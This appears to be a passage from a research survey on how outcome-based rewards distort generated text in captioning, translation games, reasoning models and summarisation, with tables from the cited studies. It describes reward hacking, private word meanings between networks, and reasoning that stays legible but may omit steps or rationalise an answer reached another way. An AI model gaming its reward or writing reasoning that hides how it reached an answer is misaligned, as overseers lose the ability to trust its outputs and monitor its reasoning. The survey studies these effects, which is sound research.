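A frozen retrieval model computes the penalty *L*. The penalty is zero when the caption matches its own image better than it matches any other image in the batch, by a set margin, and no other caption in the batch matches that image nearly as well. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to CIDEr.

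The table shows results for one captioner as λ rises. The colour score, a component of SPICE, measures how well the captions match the human captions on colours. For the last column, five people each saw a caption with two similar images, and a pair counts if at least four of them chose the right image.

| Training | CIDEr | Words per caption | Different captions for 5,000 images | Colour score | Right image of two picked by retrieval model | Pairs people got right |
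|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.8 | 9.01 | 2,982 | 11.8 | 72.4% | 54.6% |
| CIDEr only | 113.3 | 9.20 | 2,640 | 7.2 | 71.1% | 51.3% |
| λ = 1 | 114.1 | 9.28 | 3,235 | 9.3 | 75.7% | 53.2% |
| λ = 5 | 110.3 | 9.54 | 4,089 | 12.0 | 81.0% | 60.9% |
| λ = 10 | 105.5 | 9.84 | 4,471 | 12.9 | 83.7% | 65.1% |

Training on CIDEr alone reduced agreement on colours, and the identification reward raised it above its original level. This suggests that many of the added colours were correct, which the DiscriTune adjective list couldn't show. Captions also became much more varied, but grew by less than a word on average.

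A small weight even raised CIDEr slightly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) found the same in *Show, Tell and Discriminate* with a similar mixture of rewards, which they also applied to images without captions. At a weight of 1, CIDEr rose from 112.7 to 117.1, and the share of unique captions rose from 61.6% to 72.3%. At a weight of 4, CIDEr fell to 113.7.

With λ at 10, Luo and colleagues noticed that the captions were less fluent. One began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". Others described "a blue and blue airplane" and a clock tower "at night at night". Each repeats a detail that distinguishes the picture, which would be expected if the retrieval model scores a caption higher when it mentions a detail twice. Luo and colleagues had anticipated the problem because their penalty doesn't directly apply to bad grammar, so they had kept CIDEr in the reward.

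This evidence of lower fluency is weaker than the numbers in the table because it comes from the researchers' reading of examples rather than from ratings. The other models' captions also had faults. The cross-entropy model wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a toilet", and the CIDEr-only model ended its caption for the same picture with "sink in the". Still, the observation fits what happened under the pure CLIP reward.

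Luo and colleagues also tested human captions, on a separate set of 1,000 image pairs. People got 82.4% of the pairs right with the human captions and 64.6% with those from the captioner with λ at 10. The retrieval model did better with the machine captions (79.8%) than with the human ones (74.3%). On MSCOCO, then, the identification reward made captions better at helping people identify images, but they remained much worse at this than human captions. This supports the view that DiscriTune's success against alt text owed a lot to the poor quality of alt text.

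### When the listener learns too

Luo's and Dessì's retrieval models stayed fixed during training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained the captioner together with a listener network on pairs of cartoon scenes, with a reward whenever the listener picked the right scene. The listener's accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but people's accuracy with the same captions fell from 78% to 62%. One caption became the word "camping" repeated over and over.

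With a KL penalty, people's accuracy fell only to 69%. With the penalty and a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, people got 75% right, still slightly worse than with the untrained captioner. Freezing the listener therefore reduces the damage but doesn't guarantee a benefit.

In another version, the system could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so its output was grammatical and true. When training also adjusted the image networks of both captioner and listener, the listener identified the target 96% of the time and people 88%. In one case the system chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the sentence had acquired a meaning specific to the two networks. Measures of fluency or agreement with the references would not detect this, since the caption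 was itself a human reference.

Similarity to human references therefore doesn't show by itself whether a caption is damaged or useful. A larger drop in similarity doesn't necessarily mean more damage, either. CIDEr fell by 32 points on Conceptual Captions while the captions became more useful to people, but by only 8 points in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the captions began to repeat themselves.

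## Text rewarded only for the result it produces

The captioner that Lazaridou and colleagues trained with a listener network wrote captions that the listener interpreted more accurately but people understood less well. A translation experiment can measure this effect more closely because every message has a human reference to compare it with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German, and rewarded only the German. The German improved, but the intermediate English deteriorated badly. Many language models that write out their reasoning before answering are trained similarly, with a reward for the final answer and none for the reasoning.

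### The translation game

Lee and colleagues first gave both models cross-entropy training on translated talks, so the messages between them began as ordinary English. Training then continued on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in all three languages. Each step had four parts:

1. The French–English model samples an English message for a French caption.
2. The English–German model computes the probability of the human German caption, given that message.
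3. The logarithm of this probability is the reward, and REINFORCE updates the French–English model.
4. Cross-entropy training updates the English–German model, which adapts to whatever English it receives.

The human English captions served only for scoring.

The French–English model got no extra reward for producing an end marker, so it tended to repeat one token, and its messages soon became far too long. Long messages get a low BLEU score whatever their wording, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of its French source. Their figures therefore measure how much the wording drifted under this limit.

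| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| English–German model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image-matching reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both extra rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Most of the improvement in German came from training the English–German model alone, which raised German BLEU by 6.1 points. Letting the English change as well added another 2.1 points, while English BLEU fell by 14.8. The runs that kept the English closer to normal also ended with better German, so good translation did not require damaging the English.

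This is reward hacking if the English is supposed to let a person check the translation. If nobody reads the English, it is drift but hardly reward hacking, since the German did improve.

### Repeated words and new meanings

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The English–German model received this caption as the English message "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", but still produced a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. It had apparently learned to treat "teaching" as "man".

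The next table gives statistics for messages on a separate set of translated talks. The last four columns show, for each type of word, how often a message contained a word from the human reference.

| Messages from | Different tokens overall | Different tokens per message | "to" | Determiners | Nouns | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 5,303 | 19.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Starting model | 4,657 | 17.9 | – | – | – | – |
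| German reward only | 4,933 | 13.6 | 22% | 57% | 38% | 32% |
| With language-model reward | 3,819 | 14.6 | 55% | 72% | 39% | 21% |
| With both extra rewards | 4,327 | 15.7 | 62% | 74% | 43% | 33% |

Under the German reward alone, the model used more different tokens across the whole set but fewer in each message. Captioners trained on CIDEr, by contrast, had lost vocabulary, so the number of unique words across a set doesn't reliably show whether the text has been damaged. The count within each message was more informative here because it reflected the repetition.

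The model also left out many function words, such as "to" and "the". Lee and colleagues suggest that frequent words contribute little to the reward because they barely distinguish one sentence from another. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their training objective also included an entropy bonus, which counteracts REINFORCE's tendency to concentrate probability on a few words. Some of the shift towards rarer words may come from this bonus.

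In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages whose human reference contained "child", although no training text used the word that way. The English–German model translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into exactly the human German caption, which says that a child is sitting on a rock.

### Why the reward allows words to change meaning

The French–English model is rewarded only for the German that the English–German model produces from its English. If both models consistently swapped the meanings of "child" and "punk", the German and the reward would stay the same. Ordinary English has an advantage over such a code only because training starts from it.

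Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked this out for a game with two observations, two messages and two actions. A speaker sees the observation and sends "push red" or "push blue", and a listener pushes a button. Let *s* be the probability that the speaker uses the conventional message and *l* the probability that the listener interprets it conventionally. The listener pushes the right button if both follow the convention or both reverse it, so the chance of success is

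$$J=sl+(1-s)(1-l)$$

The slope of *J* is 2*l* − 1 with respect to *s*, and 2*s* − 1 with respect to *l*. Each probability therefore rises when the other is above one half and falls when the other is below. The two slopes add up to 2(*s* + *l* − 1), so the sum *s* + *l* grows if it starts above 1 and shrinks if it starts below. If the listener starts out right 60% of the time and the speaker 30% of the time, the speaker will end up sending "push blue" whenever red is needed, the listener will push the red button whenever it receives that message, and the pair will earn the full reward.

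Jacob and colleagues proved that a second task can prevent this. They added another speaker, with the same starting probabilities, whose task required the opposite action for each observation. The two speakers' initial errors then push the listener in opposite directions and cancel out. As a result, the listener settles on the conventional meaning if the probability it initially gives that meaning is even slightly above one half. The proof covers only this simple game, but training on several variants of a strategy game also reduced drift in larger neural networks.

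In the strategy game, the speaker could choose only from 500 common instructions that people had written. Every message was therefore grammatical, but its meaning could still drift, as it did with the human-written captions in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment.

### Separate repairs for fluency and meaning

Lee and colleagues tried to restore the English with two extra rewards. The first was the log-probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English. Adding this reward raised English BLEU from 12.4 to 21.6 and brought back many of the missing function words.

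The messages still lost content. They contained 21% of the reference adjectives, down from 32%, and almost the same share of the nouns as before. The message for the man at the table became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a stray quotation mark. It was much more fluent but no longer described the jacket as black. The loss probably occurred because every word lowers a message's log-probability. If the language model gives "black" a probability of 0.02, including it lowers the log-probability by 3.9 before any weighting, and "a jacket" is just as grammatical as "a black jacket".

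The language model also made the messages more probable as English without making them better translations. The messages overused frequent words and quotation marks, which are common in many collections of text used to train language models but rare in Multi30k.

The second extra reward came from a model that matches captions with photographs, and it was higher when the English message fitted the picture. Alone, it improved the wording only slightly, and English BLEU reached only 14.2. Combined with the language-model reward, it raised the share of adjectives back to 33% and the share of verbs from 18% to 26%. The message about the man became "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Lee and colleagues saw no cases of "punk" for "child" in these runs.

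The two rewards caught different errors, as the CLIP score and the grammar score did for captions. The language model could not detect a missing colour, and the image-matching model gave little incentive for correct grammar. Measuring only fluency would also have led to the wrong choice between the repaired systems. The system trained with the language-model reward alone produced slightly more probable English than the one trained with both rewards, but its messages were further from the human translations.

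The size of the benefit from images is less certain. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the benefit was about two BLEU points, and the three runs behind each average varied by nearly as much. Using a language model trained on image captions instead helped more, raising English BLEU from 21.6 to 25.1 without any image-matching reward. Adding that reward raised it to 26.2. The changes by word type are better evidence than BLEU that the two rewards have different effects.

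### Seeded iterated learning

The image-matching reward requires photographs, which most translation tasks lack. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) changed the training schedule instead. A copy of the French–English model plays the game for 4,000 steps and drifts a little. It then translates French captions, and the original model learns to imitate those translations for only 200 steps. After the English–German model has adjusted, the cycle starts again with a new copy of the updated original.

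The short imitation phase is meant to filter out scattered oddities. Regular patterns are easier to learn, so a model that imitates for only 200 steps should pick up more of them than of the oddities. In most cycles, the imitating model's English was indeed more probable under a separate language model than the English it had imitated.

Lu and colleagues compared several versions of the game. The fluency column gives the average negative log-probability under a language model of captions, so lower is better. The last column shows how often an image-matching model picked the right photograph out of 20.

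| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Fluency | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| German reward, no length cap | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| German reward, length cap | 26.9 | 23.4 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| German reward and human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

The length cap removed about 60% of the loss in English BLEU but barely improved fluency, so BLEU alone overstates the quality of the capped messages. These runs passed an approximate gradient from the English–German model back through the chosen words instead of using REINFORCE, so the drift can't be specific to REINFORCE. Adding an entropy term to one variant made both the English and the German worse, which makes it more likely that the entropy bonus contributed to the drift in the original game.

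Seeded iterated learning preserved English BLEU and gave the best German. The trained model's English was more fluent than the starting model's but did not match the photographs any better. The model also began using "data" as a filler word for things it could not translate. A caption about two women looking out at houses below became "two women looking at many houses in the data". When Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation cycles partway through and continued with the game alone, English BLEU dropped sharply while the German kept improving, which showed that the method had limited the drift without removing its cause.

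When people could check the meaning against the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the starting model in 60% of comparisons, but without the French they preferred the starting model in 59%. This would make sense if the starting model wrote better sentences and the trained model translated the French more accurately. However, there were only a few dozen comparisons for each pair of systems, so either result could be due to chance.

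Mixing human translations into training worked nearly as well in the table, but Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that the model's English collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Models trained with seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but assigned a lower probability to human translations, which suggests that they had moved away from human usage. Combining the two methods prevented the collapse and gave the highest English BLEU score.

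### Reasoning in large language models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger case of training on results. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags, but not on how the reasoning was written. DeepSeek also applied a weak KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model, but replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the drift but not limit how far it eventually went.

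Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, became hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The paper also reports that the count of words that signal checking or second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training. Three experts drew up the list of words. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. However, longer reasoning can contain more of every word, and the developers doubled the maximum length at about step 8,200. A rate per hundred words would show how much of the increase came from a change in style.

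For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

R1's developers tested the language-consistency reward by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on, while with it the language stayed stable. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. These results may not carry over exactly to the full-size R1.

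Another change besides the reward could have made R1 more readable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that R1's initial training data included R1-Zero reasoning that human annotators had corrected. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages.

### What causes the language switching

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in the output of models from different stages of training. The table shows results for 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. Switches were very rare when the problems were in English.

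| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | next-word prediction | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 |
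| DeepSeek-R1 | correct answers and language consistency | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models start mixing languages at the stage where they are rewarded for correct answers. The Qwen and QwQ figures fit this, but the DeepSeek figures are harder to reconcile with it, because R1-Zero switched languages less than R1. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they used greedy decoding, which DeepSeek had found unreliable for long reasoning. Released models also differ in more than their rewards, so successive checkpoints of a single training run provide stronger evidence. In the run they examined, mixing increased with the number of steps. Answers that mixed languages also scored higher than other answers to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them.

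A more controlled experiment produced a more complete switch. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3% as it switched to English, and accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. The same model kept to Chinese or Japanese when trained on problems in those languages. A Qwen model kept to Korean on the easy problems, but the Korean share dropped from 94.0% to 14.5% when harder ones were added.

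The proposed cause of the switch to English is that the model sometimes samples an English attempt, which is reinforced because English attempts succeed more often than Ukrainian ones. Results at a lower sampling temperature, which makes English attempts rarer, support this explanation. In that setting, 81.2% of the words stayed Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 65.6%. A language-consistency reward also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy again improved less.

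The measurements show that rewarding answers can change the language of reasoning, and they give fairly good evidence of how. The evidence that mixing languages is itself a useful strategy is weaker. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. Blocking words that a model has learned to use may also disrupt its reasoning, in which case the 5.6-point drop would overstate the benefit of mixing.

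### How legible the reasoning is

Reasoning can stay in one language and still be hard to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. When the researchers encoded or scrambled the reasoning, legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less, so the rater could detect severe damage.

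Five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, despite occasional Chinese. This is consistent with the counts of language switches, because switches are rare in English problems and usually affect only a small part of the text even in Chinese ones.

These scores are reassuring about the finished models, but they can't show how training changed the text. The starting models were not rated, and R1's developers had already tried to make its output more readable. Emmons and colleagues also rated only correct answers to test questions, and they acknowledge that their method may overestimate legibility elsewhere.

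In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models and 84,396 pieces of reasoning, text from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, but there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that training made any one model's reasoning less useful.

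### Limits of the comparison with translation

In both settings the reward ignores how the intermediate text is written, but the translation models drifted into broken English with new word meanings, while the Llama model switched to ordinary English. None of these studies of reasoning reports a word that acquired a private meaning, as "punk" did. However, they were not designed to look for one, and a fluent sentence with a changed meaning could still get a high legibility score.

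Keeping the text normal was associated with better German in the translation game, but it reduced the gain in accuracy in the Ukrainian experiment. A language-consistency reward may therefore force a trade-off between readable reasoning and correct answers that was absent from the translation game.

The English–German model had no access to the French sentence, so any information it needed had to be in the message. A reasoning model, however, can work out part of an answer internally without writing it down. Its text may therefore be legible but omit steps that mattered, which is why Emmons and colleagues measured coverage separately from legibility. Even full coverage would not prove that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote.

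The repairs can't be applied directly to reasoning either. A language-model reward could make reasoning more fluent, but there is usually no photograph or human reference to check its meaning against. Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would catch some errors, but a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached another way.

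## Summaries rewarded for overlap, factual support or human preference

A reader can check a summary against its source, which is rarely possible with a model's reasoning. Researchers have also trained summarisers on three very different rewards, so the effect of the reward is easier to see here than in most tasks. Training on word overlap produced fragmented sentences. Training on factual support made summaries shorter and more accurate. Training on human preference made them longer and better, until too much optimisation made them worse. The studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is only rough.

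### Word overlap

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced several scores for the overlap between a summary and a human reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word runs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. The usual ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean of the two.

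Suppose the reference is "police arrested the man on Monday" and the summary is "the man police arrested on Monday". All six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1. Three of the five pairs of adjacent words match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.6. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both has four words, for example "police arrested on Monday", so ROUGE-L is 0.67. Word order affects ROUGE-L, but the matching words don't have to form a sentence.

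Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward for self-critical training on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared this with cross-entropy training and with a mixture of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984, partly to make up for the different sizes of the two losses. Five people then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

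| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only summaries had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but were by far the hardest to read. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, contains the passage "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." The summary ends in fragments such as "In." and "And." Eight words of the passage match the reference summary in order, because the reference has theעwording "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" Rosberg. But the reference is describing Hamilton, while the passage has Jenson Button, who never started the race, beating Rosberg. This summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, and the cross-entropy model's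 summary had 41.6.

A count of repeated phrases would have missed this damage, because Paulus and colleagues blocked any three-word sequence from appearing twice when they generated the test summaries. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly, similar to the broken endings produced by captioning models trained on CIDEr.

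Mixed training kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and all of the readability. Its cross-entropy term works somewhat like a KL penalty, but pulls the model towards human-written summaries instead of its starting point. The raters didn't score faithfulness, though, and the mixed model's summary of the same race includes a complete sentence that the article doesn't support: "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

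ROUGE also does little to discourage copying from the article. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) later added a reward for new wording. The resulting summaries copied much less and kept a high ROUGE score, but human-written summaries still used far more new phrases.

### Factual support

One text entails another if it supports everything the other says. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, turned this relation into a reward. Their classifier, a language model with 11 billion parameters, reads an article and a summary and outputs 1 if the article entails the summary and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to 1:

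$$r(x,y)=\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)$$

A summary with a probability of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 receives −2.3. The calculation uses no human reference summary. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a summariser trained with cross-entropy.

That is an advantage on XSum, a set of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as the reference summaries. The opening often contains facts that the rest of the article omits, so a summariser that imitates it learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues trained one model with a stronger KL penalty and another with a weaker penalty and more random sampling. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary.

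| | Starting model | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Understandable, according to raters | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Words per summary | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
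| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 |

Density is roughly the average length of the word sequences that a summary copies from its article. A value near 1 rules out copying whole sentences, since a summary consisting of one 20-word sentence from the article would have a density of 20. ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with human reference summaries, fell under the weaker penalty, but this is little cause for concern because raters found only 23.6% of those references supported by their articles.

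The raters were much stricter than the classifier because they had to answer no if a summary deviated even slightly from the article. The gap was almost as wide before training, so there is little sign that training widened it by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. But once the classifier accepted 95% of summaries, more training could do little about the errors the classifier missed. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had a small invented detail, such as a name, number or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these.

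Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed between successive versions, usually to "supported". In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a specific phrase with a vaguer one, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16, it had changed the main claim.

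In a comparison of three model sizes with identical settings, the smallest, with 220 million parameters, omitted much more and ended up writing summaries half as long as the references. The larger two changed their length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can satisfy both the reward and the penalty, and that a larger starting model penalises uninformative summaries more. Small models don't always shorten their summaries this much, though. In another run, the small model's summaries only went from 20.5 words to 17.7.

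### Separating real gains from copying

Leaving out details can raise a reward for factual support because each extra detail could be wrong. If each detail has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a summary with five details is fully supported 59% of the time and one with three details 73% of the time. The shorter summary therefore gets a higher reward on average, although its details are no more reliable. Copying sentences from the article also raises the reward, since an article nearly always supports its own sentences.

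In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone can improve faithfulness. They sorted the training examples of a headline dataset by coverage, the share of a headline's words that occur in the article, and split them into four groups. They then trained the same kind of model on each group, with no attempt to improve faithfulness. Three people judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. The results form a curve showing how faithful a model can be at each level of copying.

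The table compares these control models with four other systems. The expected figures come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring controls.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Control 4, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
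| Ordinary training on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training only on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation leaves out training examples to which the model assigns very low probability. It made headlines 3.8 points more faithful than ordinary training did, but a model trained on headlines that copy more would have done about as well. The selector takes the four control models' headlines, keeps those that a classifier labels faithful, and picks the one with the most new wording. It was the only one of the four systems above the curve, and it was also above the curve on a second dataset. With 600 judgements per system, gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

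Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods owe most of their improvement to copying, but their results support a weaker claim. Along the curve, the extra copying under loss truncation accounts for only about 0.6 points of the gain. The rest came from moving up to the curve, because ordinary training had started well below it.

None of these systems used reinforcement learning, but the same test would work for any reward for factual support. Roit and colleagues trained no control models, so only a rough estimate is possible. Between neighbouring control models in the headline experiment, faithfulness rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points for each extra point of coverage. At that rate, the six-point rise in coverage on XSum would explain one to five points of the 29-point gain that raters found. The shorter length of the summaries would explain about seven more points if unsupported details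 were spread evenly over the words.

More than half of the gain would then be a real improvement. Shortening may account for more of the gain than this implies, because the model probably dropped the riskiest details first. But raters found that the shorter summaries covered the important points more often, so the missing details can't have mattered much.

### Human preference

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and trained a reward model to predict the choice. The first summary's reward minus the second's is the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first. They trained summarisers on this reward with PPO and a KL penalty. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time.

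To test how far such a reward can be optimised, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier, smaller reward model, using different KL penalties. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. Their final models had a divergence of 14 to 18. For a 50-token summary, a divergence of 250 means the policy made each token it wrote about 150 times as likely, on average, as the starting model did. The summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

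All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght" and the word "pls". Little of this repeats within a summary, so the pattern is obvious only across several. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so fluency suffered more than content. But six of the eight mention an attempted compromise, whether the subject is a fridge, old scars or a job search, and it is unlikely that all six posts described one.

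Tests of the reward models found biases that could lead to such text. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, and the larger one 26%. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, and the reward model may have picked up this preference from them, as the policy may have picked up "pls halp". The test doesn't prove that the reward model's bias led to the policy's "pls halp", since it may have used a later version of the reward model.

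The reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher about two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. Training against a reward model lengthened the summaries. On news articles, the largest model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for its supervised counterpart.

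A longer summary can cover more, so people may have preferred the trained model's summaries partly for their length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the systems that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. With this logarithm set to zero, which represents equal length, the expected preference for the largest model over the human references fell by about five points, to 65%. Length explained about a third of the model's lead over the supervised model, so most of the improvement seems to come from other factors.

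Copying decreased in the larger model and increased in the smaller one. The share of two-word runs taken from the Reddit post fell from 48.9% to 46.0% in the larger model and rose from 49.0% to 53.3% in the smaller. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), summarisers trained on human preferences copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. When training began from a supervised summariser, these figures were 6% and 30%. Stiennon and colleagues add that the people who judged the earlier summaries liked copied text and often disagreed with the researchers. The amount of copying therefore depends on the starting model and the judges as well as on the kind of reward.

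The 2020 experiments also compared overlap directly with human preference. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from one supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer samples and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE matched people's choices only about 50% of the time, the level expected by chance.

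### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the copying problem clearer. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a task close to summarisation, in which a model answers a question from several retrieved passages. The reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and *s_c* and *s_a* are the rates at which the passages support copied sentences and the model's own, then

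$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

On one dataset, human annotators judged 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences to be unsupported. At those rates, a model that copies ten more sentences in every hundred raises its reward by about one point, even if the sentences it writes itself become no more reliable.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released." The last column shows how often the answers contained the expected facts.

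| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

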